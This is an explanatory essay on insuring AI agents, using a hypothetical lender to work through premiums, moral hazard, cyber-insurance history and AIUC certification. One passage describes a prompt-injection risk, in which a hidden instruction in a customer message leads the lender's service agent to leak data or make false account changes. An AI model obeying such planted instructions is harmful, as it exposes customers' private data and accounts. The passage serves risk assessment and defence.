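The verdict is too harsh for any single insured company. To show that the average loss is unpredictable, CSIS compares the C$812 that Air Canada paid with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But a chatbot's mistake about a fare and the use of pirated books to train a model have little in common except the technology, and grouping risks this different would make other industries look uninsurable too. The lender's small errors each cost about $8,000, and the number of its customers limits how much the big fault could cost.

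A limit also caps the insurer's loss on any one policy at $10 million, but it doesn't help when a thousand policyholders claim at once. The Geneva Association accepts that its ratings are subjective. It finds that traditional AI, which makes predictions within a narrow task, meets the criteria fairly well. The lender should therefore find its credit model easier to insure than its agent.

CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental failure, and it is the one the lender can do most about. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, the organisers warned that most answers rested on opinion, not data, because insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had mature governance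 for autonomous agents. The underwriters look too optimistic, although the two surveys covered different groups and different questions.

### What underwriters ask for

Insurers normally price a policy using years of past claims. AI agents have almost no claims history, and claims from 2024 would involve models that nobody uses any more. Underwriters therefore have to rely on other evidence.

An insurer's cheapest source of information is a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues would ask whether the agent talks to customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people supervise it, and who is responsible for the risk. They would also ask for the lender's test logs, incident plan and records of near misses. Questionnaires are quick, but insurance customers often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and the answers describe only one day of the year.

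A good question is whether the person in charge knows the "rule of two", which says that an agent should have no more than two of three powers: handling untrusted input, seeing private data, and sending messages outside or making important changes. The lender's service agent has all three, because it takes messages from anyone who logs in as a customer, reads their contracts, replies to them, and changes their accounts. A hidden instruction in one message could make it leak data or make a false change. The lender could reduce this danger by having separate software check and carry out every change without seeing the customer's message.

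In **performance tests**, an evaluator can run the agent through realistic conversations to estimate how often it fails, then attack it to find out how badly it can fail. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters use the results in place of past claims. The results describe the current system, which past claims can't do, and they distinguish between two companies that use the same foundation model in different ways.

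Tests of this kind, which Trout and colleagues substitute for past claims, work much better for the lender's small errors than for the systematic fault it wants to insure, which is the loss that matters most to the insurer. An error that occurs in one conversation out of 20,000 is a property of the current agent, and enough tests would reveal it. The 1% yearly chance of a systematic fault comes mostly from updates that don't exist yet, so testing the current version can't measure it.

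Near misses are more useful here. Suppose the lender's own checks caught three serious faults in updates last year, before any customer saw them. If those checks catch 99% of such faults, the yearly risk of one getting through is about 3%. If they catch only 90%, about one will get through every three years. Both calculations depend on the catch rate, which the lender can only guess, though it could test its guess by planting faults. The insurer should ask for the near-miss log, but a lender that wants a low price has a reason to record fewer near misses.

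**System features** are the details of how the customer has built its AI. An underwriter should charge less when the surrounding software enforces a limit on the agent's actions than when the limit is only written into the agent's instructions. Such details can affect the price substantially. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

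The customer's sector affects how much a mistake costs. A model that trades shares for a brokerage is far more likely to cause an expensive loss within minutes than the same model summarising documents inside a law firm. Underwriters also need to know how heavily the customer uses AI. They often estimate this from the customer's revenue, but the number of conversations is a better measure, because one lender might hold 10,000 conversations a year and another with the same revenue might hold 1,000,000.

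### Working out the lender's premium

Trout and colleagues put all this into a simple formula. They multiply the cost of an incident by its probability and the amount of use, adjust for the system's features, the sector and the risk of many claims at once, and then divide by one minus the profit margin. The insurer will have good evidence for some of these numbers but will have to guess others, so the result is less exact than it looks.

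Suppose an insurer offers the lender a policy that pays up to $10 million per event above a $500,000 deductible. The lender pays for all its $8,000 errors itself, because even a year's worth of them total less than the deductible.

After the $40 million fault, the lender pays the first $500,000 and the insurer pays the next $10 million. That leaves $29.5 million above the limit, so the lender pays $30 million in total. With a 1% chance of the fault each year, the expected claim is

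1% × $10 million = $100,000 a year.

If the insurer wants claims to take up 60% of the premium, leaving the rest for expenses, capital and profit, it will charge

$100,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ $167,000 a year.

If the real chance of the fault is 3%, the expected claim rises to $300,000 and the premium to $500,000. An insurer that still charged $167,000 would, on average, pay out $1.80 in claims for every dollar it collected.

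| Yearly chance of the fault | Most the insurer pays | Expected claim | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | $167,000 |
| 3% | $10 million | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| 1% | $39.5 million | $395,000 | $658,000 |
| 3% | $39.5 million | $1,185,000 | $1,975,000 |

The insurer can't easily find out which probability is right. It would learn little from ten years without a fault at one lender, but it would learn faster from a group. If it covered 100 similar lenders with independent risks, the chance of a year with no faults at any of them would be 37% under the lower probability and only 5% under the higher. But by the time it had several years of such data, the lenders would be using different models.

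An insurer that considered a lender's risk equally likely to be 1% or 3% would charge $333,000. That price encourages adverse selection, because it is twice the fair price for a lender that knows its risk is 1%.

Two details of the wording could change these figures completely. The first is the meaning of "event". The calculation treats the 5,000 misread contracts as one event, not as 5,000 separate losses, each below the deductible. Courts have found such questions hard even for physical disasters, and billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The lender should ask for a clause that counts all losses from the same update or faulty version as one event.

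The second is an exclusion for faults in the foundation model. If half of all systematic faults start there, it cuts the expected claim to $50,000 and the fair premium to about $83,000. A lender that accepts the exclusion but still pays $167,000 is paying for cover it doesn't have. It may also face a dispute over where the fault began. Trout and colleagues warn that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell whether the foundation model or the customer's own configuration caused a loss.

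Whether the lender should pay $167,000 a year for an expected payout of $100,000 depends mainly on how much money it has. If it could survive a loss of up to $35 million, the policy would save it from bankruptcy by reducing its share of the loss from $40 million to $30 million. If it had $100 million to spare, it could cover the whole loss itself and save an average of $67,000 a year by not buying the policy. If it had only $20 million, the fault would bankrupt it even with the policy, and the insurer's $10 million would go towards its customers' claims.

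## Whether insurance makes policyholders more careful

Once the lender buys a $10 million policy, it has less to lose from a systematic fault and may spend less on preventing one. But the insurer has $10 million at stake and may push the lender to take more care. Legal scholars and economists have long argued about which effect is stronger.

To settle the argument, we would have to compare the harm a company causes with insurance to the harm it would cause under the same liability without insurance. If the insured company causes less, its insurer has had what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect". Suppose the lender relaxes after buying its policy, and its expected losses rise by $100,000 a year. If the insurer's advice then lowers them by $60,000, the advice is useful, but expected losses are still $40,000 a year higher than they would be without insurance. Insurance also pays victims, which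 is a good reason to have it whether or not it makes policyholders more careful.

### How cover weakens the incentive

Daily reviews of 60 of the agent's conversations would cost the lender $73,000 a year and limit the loss from the systematic fault to about $2.2 million instead of $40 million. Assume that the lender has enough money to pay for the whole fault itself, and that its premium stays the same whether or not anyone reads the conversations. The value of the reviews to the lender then depends on how much cover it has:

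| Cover above a $500,000 deductible | Lender's expected loss without reviews | With reviews | Yearly saving from reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $400,000 | $22,000 | $378,000 |
| $10 million | $300,000 | $5,000 | $295,000 |
| $39.5 million | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

The reviews, which cost $73,000, are still well worth the money if the policy has a $10 million limit, because the lender pays for any loss above the limit and the reviews keep the loss below it. They save the lender nothing if the insurance covers the whole loss.

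Deductibles are a standard remedy for moral hazard, but the deductible doesn't help here because the lender pays the first $500,000 whether it catches the fault after two days or five weeks. A deductible gives a company some reason to prevent a loss, but no reason to limit the loss once it exceeds the deductible.

The insurer can restore the incentive by discounting the premium if the lender reviews conversations. Full cover would cost the lender about $658,000 a year without reviews. The reviews would cut the insurer's expected claim from $395,000 to $17,000, so it could afford a very large discount. A 12% discount ($79,000) would pay for the reviews, but a 10% discount ($66,000) would not. To offer the right discount, the insurer has to know that staff actually read the conversations and check them against the contracts.

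Moral hazard may be weaker in practice than this arithmetic implies. Trout cites an experiment in which insurance reduced people's care more for fairly likely risks than for very unlikely ones, perhaps because they hardly noticed the unlikely ones even without insurance. Insurance can do little to reduce a lender's precautions against a once-in-a-century fault that the lender has never considered.

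Insurance can also change how outsiders behave. Kidnappers may demand more if they know the victim has ransom insurance, and so may criminals who lock up a company's computers. If these criminals learned that a lender had a $10 million policy, they might target it and set their price to match. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) argues that deductibles and compulsory precautions are poorly suited to this problem. Deductibles act on the policyholder, but insurance has changed the criminal's incentives.

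### The case for insurers as private regulators

The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Logue make the best-known defence of insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which they condensed for the Cato Institute as *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. They argue that insurance turns a vague threat of liability into a list of precautions with prices attached. The insurer has a motive to do this well because, once it has collected the premium, every loss it prevents adds to its profit. If it discovers a cheap precaution before its rivals, it can require it, charge less and win customers.

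An insurer's main tool for making policyholders more careful is a premium that depends on risk. A government rule usually requires the same precaution from everyone, but an insurer can offer a discount for taking it and let each company decide. A $79,000 discount for reviewing conversations would persuade a lender that can do it for $73,000, but not one that would have to pay $100,000.

Insurers also inspect and advise. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to landfills to check how the owner built them and disposes of waste. An insurer may also accept the answers on an application form and investigate them thoroughly only if the customer makes a claim. If the lender had falsely written that its software blocks large fee waivers, the insurer could cancel the policy and refuse to pay. This is much cheaper than inspecting every applicant, and it gives them all a reason to be honest.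 But Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge that an insurer can abuse it by asking vague questions and later calling the answers false.

One argument is that insurers can encourage precautions that also protect other people. Lojack is a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. It deters thieves in general, so it also protects other car owners. Buyers aren't paid for that benefit to others, so too few drivers buy one. An insurer that covers many cars in the same city gains from the wider protection, and insurers often give Lojack owners a 20% discount. For similar reasons, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests new cars, which no single driver would pay for.

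All this shows that insurers have useful tools, but it is weaker evidence that they use them well enough to overcome moral hazard. The scholars cite some direct evidence that in workers' compensation, the compulsory insurance for injuries at work, adjusting premiums to each employer's record made workplaces safer, especially at larger companies. But much of the literature describes what insurers do without measuring the results. Baker and Swedloff, who examine insurers' activities in five areas including medical malpractice, present their work as a framework to guide further research.

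### Electrical fires and anaesthesia

Trout and colleagues cite two precedents for AI insurance. In the first, American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. A fire insurer couldn't examine every lamp and switch in the buildings it covered, but a shared laboratory could test a product once against a written standard, and every insurer and builder could use the result.

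Insurers clearly deserve credit for the laboratory, but it is harder to say how much they deserve for preventing fires. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue, the insurance industry developed many fire prevention standards, which builders, firefighters, courts and lawmakers then adopted. A house might therefore have safe wiring because an insurer offered a discount, because the city required it, or because electricians had learned to do it that way.

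To measure how much insurers reduced electrical fires, we would need to compare towns they influenced with similar towns they didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that fires fell from 20 to 8 a year for every 10,000 buildings in the first group and from 20 to 14 in the second. Insurers could then claim credit for half of the improvement in the first group. Without the second group, we couldn't tell whether insurers had caused all, some or none of it. The standards spread so widely that a good comparison would be hard to find.

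The second history is about anaesthesia, where researchers in the Closed Claims Project pooled the files of finished malpractice claims to find out what had gone wrong. Pooling helps because serious mistakes are rare. If one claim in 50 involves a misplaced breathing tube, an insurer with 20 anaesthesia claims has a 67% chance of never having seen one. A pool of 1,000 claims should contain about 20, enough for researchers to notice the pattern and ask which monitor would have detected the problem. Trout and colleagues write that the resulting best practices helped reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get.

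Doctors did much of the work of reducing malpractice losses. In APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*, a Californian malpractice insurer recalls that anaesthetists realised they would have to help control their own losses if their specialty was to remain insurable. Their professional society wrote standards for monitoring patients during operations, and the insurer began adding these to its policies. Anaesthesia claims had already fallen while it was still doing so, so its use of the standards can't explain the fall, though its earlier terms for anaesthetists may have helped.

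The insurers contributed the claim files and the threat of losing cover. The doctors wrote the standards and changed how they worked, and better monitoring equipment arrived in the same years. In *Preventing Malpractice*, Schepers discusses anaesthesia quality as a matter of professional self-regulation. That emphasis seems right, and insurers probably deserve less credit here than for electrical safety.

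Neither history gives a percentage for the effect of insurance. But in both, insurers seem to have helped most by producing or sharing knowledge that no single policyholder could have gathered, and less by adjusting premiums. AI insurers could do the same with incident reports, although the lessons would go out of date faster because foundation models change from year to year, unlike wiring and the human body.

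### What happened in cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) think cyber insurance is a better guide to AI. Insurers have sold it for more than two decades, and Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to reduce policyholders' exposure to attacks.

Cyber insurers' problems began with a lack of data. State laws required companies to report breaches of personal data, but companies could keep most other attacks secret, and usually did so to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers therefore had little idea how often these attacks happened or what they cost. Early cyber policies mostly covered data breaches because insurers had some figures on those.

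Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its protections. For example, a company could truthfully report using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it used it for email but not for its administrators' accounts. Insurers could have inspected more closely, but brokers and customers disliked intrusive checks, and a competitor might have skipped them.

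Insurers set most premiums by revenue and sector. Suppose half the companies in a sector can expect $20,000 a year in losses from attacks and the other half $60,000. An insurer that wants claims to take up 60% of premiums can meet that target by charging every company about $67,000. But a company that improves its security enough to move from the risky half to the safe half saves nothing on its premium.

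Then, in 2019 and 2020, insurers received an unexpected wave of ransomware claims. They doubled or tripled many policyholders' premiums. Trout blames the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly on the pandemic and says cyber insurance has otherwise been profitable. In 2017, for example, two huge attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims in the US market came to only 32.4% of premiums. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the wave to 2019. Profits also don't show that insurers made anyone safer. As the $67,000 premium shows, a price can be right on average and wrong for every customer, and Trout accepts that the industry's results are weak evidence of how well it prices individual companies.

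After a cyberattack, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to write down which protections were in place, because the other side could use the record in court. As a result, insurers may not be able to tell which protections work even from their own claim files, the kind of record the Closed Claims Project depended on.

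The same could happen to the lender. If its lawyers kept the cause of 5,000 misread contracts out of writing, neither its validators nor the insurer could learn from the fault. A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm or by making claims harder to win. If $150,000 of better tests and $20,000 of legal work would reduce claims by the same amount, the insurer has a financial reason to prefer the legal work.

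### Did insured companies become more secure?

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favourable account, in which cyber insurers helped to make multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers now commonly require it, and some scan their customers' internet-facing systems for weaknesses. A scan improves on the questionnaire because it doesn't depend on what the customer says, but it can't show whether employees approve every login request without looking. Regulators and software companies were also promoting multi-factor authentication, so insurers deserve only part of the credit.

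Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many insurers require such protections, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which ones matter most. CSIS similarly says that the market took about 20 years to mature and still never developed a way to verify customers' security, which insurers would need to get customers to reduce their risk instead of only pricing it.

No study seems to cleanly measure whether buying cyber insurance made companies more secure. Trout cites Talesh and Cunningham (2021), who found that big data and AI had changed insurers' behaviour very little, and mostly in symbolic ways, but they studied insurers rather than break-ins. A simple comparison of insured and uninsured companies would mislead, because insurers may turn away applicants with the weakest security, and the companies most afraid of an attack may be the most eager to buy. The cyber evidence is therefore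 strong on what insurers lacked, but much weaker on whether insurance left their customers better or worse off.

Studies of car insurance have measured the effect more directly. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers could let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and they became 30% safer once monitored. Comparing the volunteers with other drivers would therefore overstate the effect of monitoring. Suppose drivers in general have 10 accidents a year per thousand, and the volunteers had 8 before monitoring and 5.6 with it. Monitoring cut the volunteers' accidents by 30%, but their new rate is 44% below the general one. Another study found strong evidence that having car insurance makes drivers less careful, so the monitoring, rather than the insurance itself, seems to have made the volunteers safer.

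Studies of pollution suggest that insurance against oil spills, leaking storage tanks and similar disasters reduced harm. Insurance against small, frequent pollution at best reduced it slightly, and sometimes seems to have increased it. An AI insurer should therefore not expect coverage for frequent small errors to have the same effect as coverage for a single enormous fault.

### Trout's two-step framework

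Trout tries to explain why the results differ so much in a December 2025 article. He works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but states that it did not fund the research. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the work. AIUC could still benefit if policymakers accepted his conclusions. But he also finds that insurers can improve relatively little when AI causes small, frequent harm to customers, which is a kind of failure AIUC covers.

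He first asks why companies take too little care without insurance. If liability and competition already made them take the right amount of care, insurance could only add moral hazard. Insurers can help when something distorts a company's decisions. The company may be too poor to pay for the harm it could cause, or expect the government to rescue it. Its managers may treat a 1% risk as zero, or expect to have left before anything goes wrong. It may also invest too little in safety research because rivals would copy the results.

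These distortions tend to do more damage when the victims are outsiders. Customers who hear that a product is dangerous can buy another one, which gives the company a reason to be careful even without a lawsuit. People living next to a chemical plant can't put that kind of pressure on it.

The smaller lender, with only $5 million in assets, would save only $50,000 a year by spending $150,000 on tests. If it had cover for the full $40 million fault, its premium would be about $667,000 without the tests and almost nothing with them, so it would run the tests. But it won't buy that cover voluntarily, because it would be paying $667,000 to remove an expected loss of $50,000, so someone else, such as a business partner, has to require it.

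Trout's second step is to ask whether insurers can and will do anything about the distortion. He considers four conditions:

- **The policyholder.** Large companies keep better records, and their premiums can pay for an inspection.
- **The risk.** Insurers do best with sudden losses that they can trace to a cause. If a claim arrives twenty years after the mistake, a higher premium comes too late to change anything.
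- **The insurer.** Specialists tend to do better than generalists. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums to the results. Mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, also have a good record, partly because the owners keep the savings from preventing a loss.
- **The market.** Competition can discourage insurers from investing in safety, a point that Trout takes from two prominent sceptics, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz.

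An insurer has less reason to pay for better tests if it covers only a small part of the market and its competitors can copy them. Suppose an insurer could spend $500,000 on new tests that lower each lender's yearly risk of a fault from 1% to 0.9%. With a $10 million policy for each lender, that saves the insurer $10,000 per lender a year. If it covers all 100 lenders in the market, it saves $1 million a year and recovers its money in six months. If it covers only ten and the other insurers copy the tests, it saves $100,000 a year and needs five years to recover its money, by which time the tests will be out of date.

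Clear law also encourages prevention. Where courts hold companies liable without proof of carelessness, lawyers have less to dispute, so money is better spent on preventing harm than on litigation.

In his reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout argues for "engagement and intervention" and against blind optimism. He adds in his article that even crudely set premiums can do some good. If the lender's $167,000 premium depended on how much it used the agent, it would come to about 17 cents per conversation, nearly as much as the 20 cents it pays the developer. The lender might then stop using the agent for conversations that hardly need it, which would reduce harm without making the remaining conversations safer. A premium based on revenue wouldn't have this effect.

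Trout's framework doesn't estimate how large any of these effects are. He relies mostly on economic theory and says his model needs more testing against evidence. The framework is a good guide to where insurance might help, but people who accept all of it could still disagree about whether a particular policy does more good than harm.

### A small deployer and a frontier developer

A mortgage broker with ten employees that uses a service agent like the lender's might buy $1 million of cover for 2% of the limit, or $20,000 a year. If the insurer spends 60% of that on claims, it has $8,000 left for everything else. Having an engineer examine the agent for a week might cost $10,000, so the insurer will send a questionnaire instead, however much it cares about safety.

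Insurance also has less to correct in the broker's case, because most of the AI agent's victims would be the broker's own customers, who can complain and leave, and the broker can afford to pay for the agent's small errors. The main distortion in the broker's incentives is that it couldn't pay for a big error. Insurance could still help by setting a few conditions that are easy to verify, such as a software-enforced cap on the agent's powers. A mark from a testing laboratory would help more, because one examination could serve thousands of brokers.

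By contrast, an insurer could afford to study a frontier developer closely. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars for AI catastrophes might cost 6% to 10% of the limit. At 6%, a $300 million policy would bring in $18 million a year, and an insurer that spent 60% of that on claims would have $7.2 million for everything else. That could pay for several engineers to study only this customer. Industry insiders also told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million.

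The distortions are also larger. Frontier developers are racing each other for customers, and their safety research benefits competitors. An accident at one company could damage the reputation of all of them, but the company that took the risk would suffer only part of that damage. Many are young companies that have never experienced a disaster. Inability to pay is less of a problem for the richest companies. Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion liability, while most start-ups could not. His figures for the start-ups date from 2025, and the biggest start-ups have grown a lot since.

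But there are hardly any insurers like the one in this example. Ordinary policies exclude many of the worst catastrophes, and most people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them work for the developers. A rich developer can also insure itself through a subsidiary (a captive), which has little reason to be stricter than its parent. Trout therefore expects insurance to make frontier developers more careful only if governments require the right kind of cover.

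So the broker can buy a policy, but the policy will probably change little about how the broker behaves. A strict insurer could do the most good for the developer, which can't easily find coverage. Our original lender is in between. Its $167,000 premium leaves the insurer about $67,000 after expected claims, enough to pay for a two-week, $20,000 inspection if the insurer thinks it worthwhile.

### How to recognise a policy that changes behaviour

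Before buying, the lender can test whether an insurer rewards care by asking for two quotes, one for the agent as it is and one for the same agent with daily reviews and a hard limit on what it can promise. If the prices are the same, the insurer isn't rewarding care. If they differ, the lender should compare the discount with the cost of the precautions, since a $66,000 discount won't persuade a lender to spend $73,000 on precautions.

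It can also ask who will examine the agent, and what would make the insurer refuse or withdraw cover. An insurer that has never rejected an applicant for poor controls, or told one to fix them, probably doesn't examine applicants closely. It is also a good sign if policyholders must report major changes during the year, such as a new foundation model, and the insurer then checks the agent again.

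Strict policy conditions alone are weak evidence that insurance makes policyholders more careful. A lender's policy might require human approval of every account change, but if nobody checks compliance until the lender makes a claim, the condition may do more to help the insurer avoid paying than to prevent mistakes. Before the policy starts, the lender should ask the insurer to confirm that the lender's controls meet the conditions.

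The lender can learn just as much from what the insurer plans to do after an incident. A useful policy pays for engineers as well as lawyers and requires a written account of the cause. The lender should insist on a technical record that its validators can use, though its lawyers may have good reasons to keep some of their advice confidential. The lender can also ask what the insurer has learned from other customers' claims and whether it shares those lessons.

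A regulator can see patterns that a single buyer can't. If 100 lenders of similar size but very different quality all pay premiums between $160,000 and $175,000, their insurer isn't telling them apart. The regulator could also ask insurers to choose at random which customers to inspect first, then compare the results. Suppose 200 lenders average 50 small errors a year, with a standard deviation of about 25 in their underlying rates, and the insurer inspects half of them. The difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 3.7. If inspections cut errors by 30%, or 15 per lender, the effect would be clear, but a 10% cut, or 5 per lender, could easily be missed.

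Systematic faults are too rare for this method, because 200 lenders would suffer only about two a year in total. The regulator would instead have to read the insurer's inspection reports and check whether anyone fixed the problems the inspectors found.

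## Using internal control, audits and insurance together

The lender's validators, its auditor and its insurer all want to know how the service agent fails, and each can learn from the others. The validators' records become evidence for the auditor, and the auditor's report helps the underwriter set a price. After a loss, the claim file should show which control failed, so that the validators can fix that control and test for the same failure in future. Some information gets lost each time it is passed on, and somebody usually has a reason to withhold some of it.

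| From | To | What arrives | What gets lost | Who might withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | Auditor | Test results, logs, unresolved faults | Doubts that nobody wrote down; whatever the developer keeps secret | Managers who want a pass |
| Auditor | Underwriter | A conclusion, its scope, open findings | Raw results; changes since the audit | The lender, which wants a low premium |
| Lender | Insurer's claims staff | The cause and cost of a loss | Errors below the deductible; harm nobody claims for | The lender's managers and lawyers |
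| Insurer | Validators | Lessons from other customers' claims | Details that would identify those customers | An insurer that doesn't want to help its competitors |

Suppose the validators notice in March that the staff who review conversations rarely open the customer's contract, so these reviewers would miss a wrong answer that sounds right. The validators write a report about it. In May the auditor checks 60 reviews, finds a signed form for each, and reports that daily monitoring takes place, with one open finding about its quality. In June the lender's broker sends the underwriter a questionnaire with "daily monitoring" ticked. Nobody has lied, but the underwriter now believes that the monitoring works, which the validators have good reason to doubt. The underwriter could have avoided this by asking for the list of open findings as well as the questionnaire.

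If the agent misreads 5,000 contracts in October, investigating the claim should bring up the March finding again. Trout and colleagues want insurers to line up technical experts in advance and to encourage or require a structured report on the cause before they settle a major claim. They also want the lessons to reach underwriters much faster than the usual yearly cycle allows. If a disputed claim takes 18 months to settle and the developer updates its model every month, lessons about the model may be useless by then, though it will still be useful to know that reviewers don't open the contracts.

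*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a technical way to protect evidence as it passes between parties. Every test report and log would get a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the document. The auditor, the insurer and later a court could then confirm that they were reading the same version. The system would also withhold approval for an AI deployment if a required type of document were missing. The design has not been trialled, and it can't reveal a finding that a validator never wrote down.

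### What an audit is worth to an underwriter

The underwriter has to turn an auditor's conclusion that the lender's controls work into an estimate of how likely a $40 million fault is. Suppose that, among the 1,000 lenders in the earlier example, the yearly chance of the fault is 3% for the 200 with unsafe agents and 0.5% for the 800 with safe ones. The average is 1%, which gives the original premium of $167,000 for $10 million of cover.

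| What the underwriter has | Share of agents that are unsafe | Average chance of the fault | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 20% | 1.00% | $167,000 |
| A pass from the careful auditor | 7% | 0.68% | $114,000 |
| A pass from the lax auditor | 19% | 0.98% | $163,000 |

A pass from the careful auditor should save the lender $53,000 a year, and a pass from the lax auditor about $4,000. But an underwriter who can't tell the two auditors apart has to offer the same discount for both. Lenders that only want the discount will choose whichever auditor is cheaper and easier to satisfy, probably the lax one. Once most have done so, the discount the insurer can afford falls towards $4,000, which wouldn't pay for any serious audit.

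Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh gave a similar warning at a panel described in *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026). Without standards for rigorous audits, he expects assurance to become a box-ticking exercise in which suppliers compete on price. He also pointed out that insurers that base prices on general lawsuit trends give nobody a reason to make a system safer.

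Insurers and auditors are partly waiting for each other. Partnership on AI expects insurance to eventually increase the use of independent assurance, but says insurers need better assurance before they can do much to promote it.

### One company that tests, certifies and insures

AIUC avoids some of the handovers by doing most of the work itself. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements such as keeping logs of the agent's actions for investigations, where the law and contracts permit, and telling people when they are talking to an AI.

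According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC helps a company seeking certification close any gaps in its controls, then tests its agent for failures such as hallucinations, prompt injection and data leaks, before an auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, reports that the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited, only assesses its clients and does not advise them.

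The cybersecurity executive Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the auditor returns every year and AIUC repeats its own tests every quarter. A certified company can apply for AIUC's insurance.

ElevenLabs was the first company with a policy of this kind for voice agents. The policy can cover losses such as those caused by an agent giving a customer wrong information. The agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if the split was even. Even a perfect score on 417 independent tests would be consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 140. The tests are deliberately hostile, so this rate can't be compared with the lender's one error in 20,000 ordinary conversations. But thousands of tests are less reassuring than they sound, and ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't give the number of failures.

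Zeltser considers the certificate useful evidence that somebody tested the agent, but he has reservations. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the applicant decides which agent to certify and which tools and data to include. In the safety and society areas, a company can meet some requirements with documents alone. CompliancePoint's list is consistent with this, since it includes a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. The certificate also reflects only the yearly audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly test.

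The lender would still need its own monitoring because quarterly tests, though frequent for an audit, could catch its fault too late. If a bad update arrived the day after a test, the fault would reach all 5,000 customers in about five weeks, and the next test would be about eight weeks after that.

Armilla started in 2021 as a company that evaluates AI systems and added liability insurance in April 2025. According to the panel's written answers in Buckley's article, a technical evaluation of the system is a core part of how Armilla decides whether to offer cover. Armilla examines the models, how the customer uses them, and the customer's policies. It has refused cover when an applicant's controls were immature and it couldn't assess the risk with confidence. It often refers such applicants to advisers who can help them qualify later.

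These refusals suggest that the tests influence Armilla's decisions, though the information comes from the company itself. It is harder to tell how much a good test result lowers the price of insurance. In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, Wahl (2026) sets out Armilla's view that insurers who price AI risk accurately will charge less to companies with independent assurance. Wahl gives no figure for the discount and accepts that ways of measuring AI risk are still maturing.

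### Should the certifier sell the policy?

An ordinary auditor that wrongly passes the lender's agent may lose some reputation, but an insurer that makes the same mistake has to pay claims. Trout and colleagues see this as the main advantage of involving insurers, because the firms that sell assurance have no financial stake comparable to the risk they assess. Rune Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". A firm that both audits and insures also has the test results and the claims, so it can add a test soon after it pays for a new kind of failure.

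Zeltser is mainly concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that, unlike a rating agency, AIUC would suffer directly from losses on the AI agents it certifies.

The strength of that reply depends on how much of each claim the certifier pays. Kvist describes "leading insurers" as insuring certified companies, which suggests that other firms bear at least part of the losses. Suppose a certifier keeps 20% of the lender's $167,000 premium as commission and pays 10% of any claim, while other insurers pay the rest. If it certifies an unsafe agent with a 3% yearly chance of the fault, it earns $33,000 and can expect to pay $30,000, so it gains slightly from a certificate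 it should have refused. If it kept the whole premium and paid every claim itself, it would earn $167,000 but expect to pay $300,000. The lender should ask AIUC, or any similar firm, which arrangement is closer to its own.

Even an insurer that pays every claim in full cares only about the losses it has insured. With a $10 million limit, it pays the same whether the lender's fault costs $10.5 million or $40 million. It also has no financial reason to test whether the scoring model wrongly rejects applicants from one part of town, since those applicants are unlikely to claim. An auditor with no stake in the insurance may look more closely at how the model treats them if the client, a regulator or a business partner asks for it.

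Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for keeping the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes this model to lawmakers. Separation removes the conflict of interest that arises when one company sells policies and sets the tests, but it also means the tester no longer loses money on claims. A reasonable compromise is to let the insurer run its own tests and set its own price, while an outside firm that earns nothing from the policy decides whether to grant the certificate. AIUC's use of outside auditors is a step towards this, though AIUC accredits them and the applicant chooses among them.

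### Licensing the checkers

Fathom and others want governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether AI systems meet safety standards. CSIS recommends the same to help insurers verify their customers' controls, along with faster work on standards that IVOs can check against. Licences could also help underwriters tell careful auditors from lax ones, provided the government revokes the lax ones' licences.

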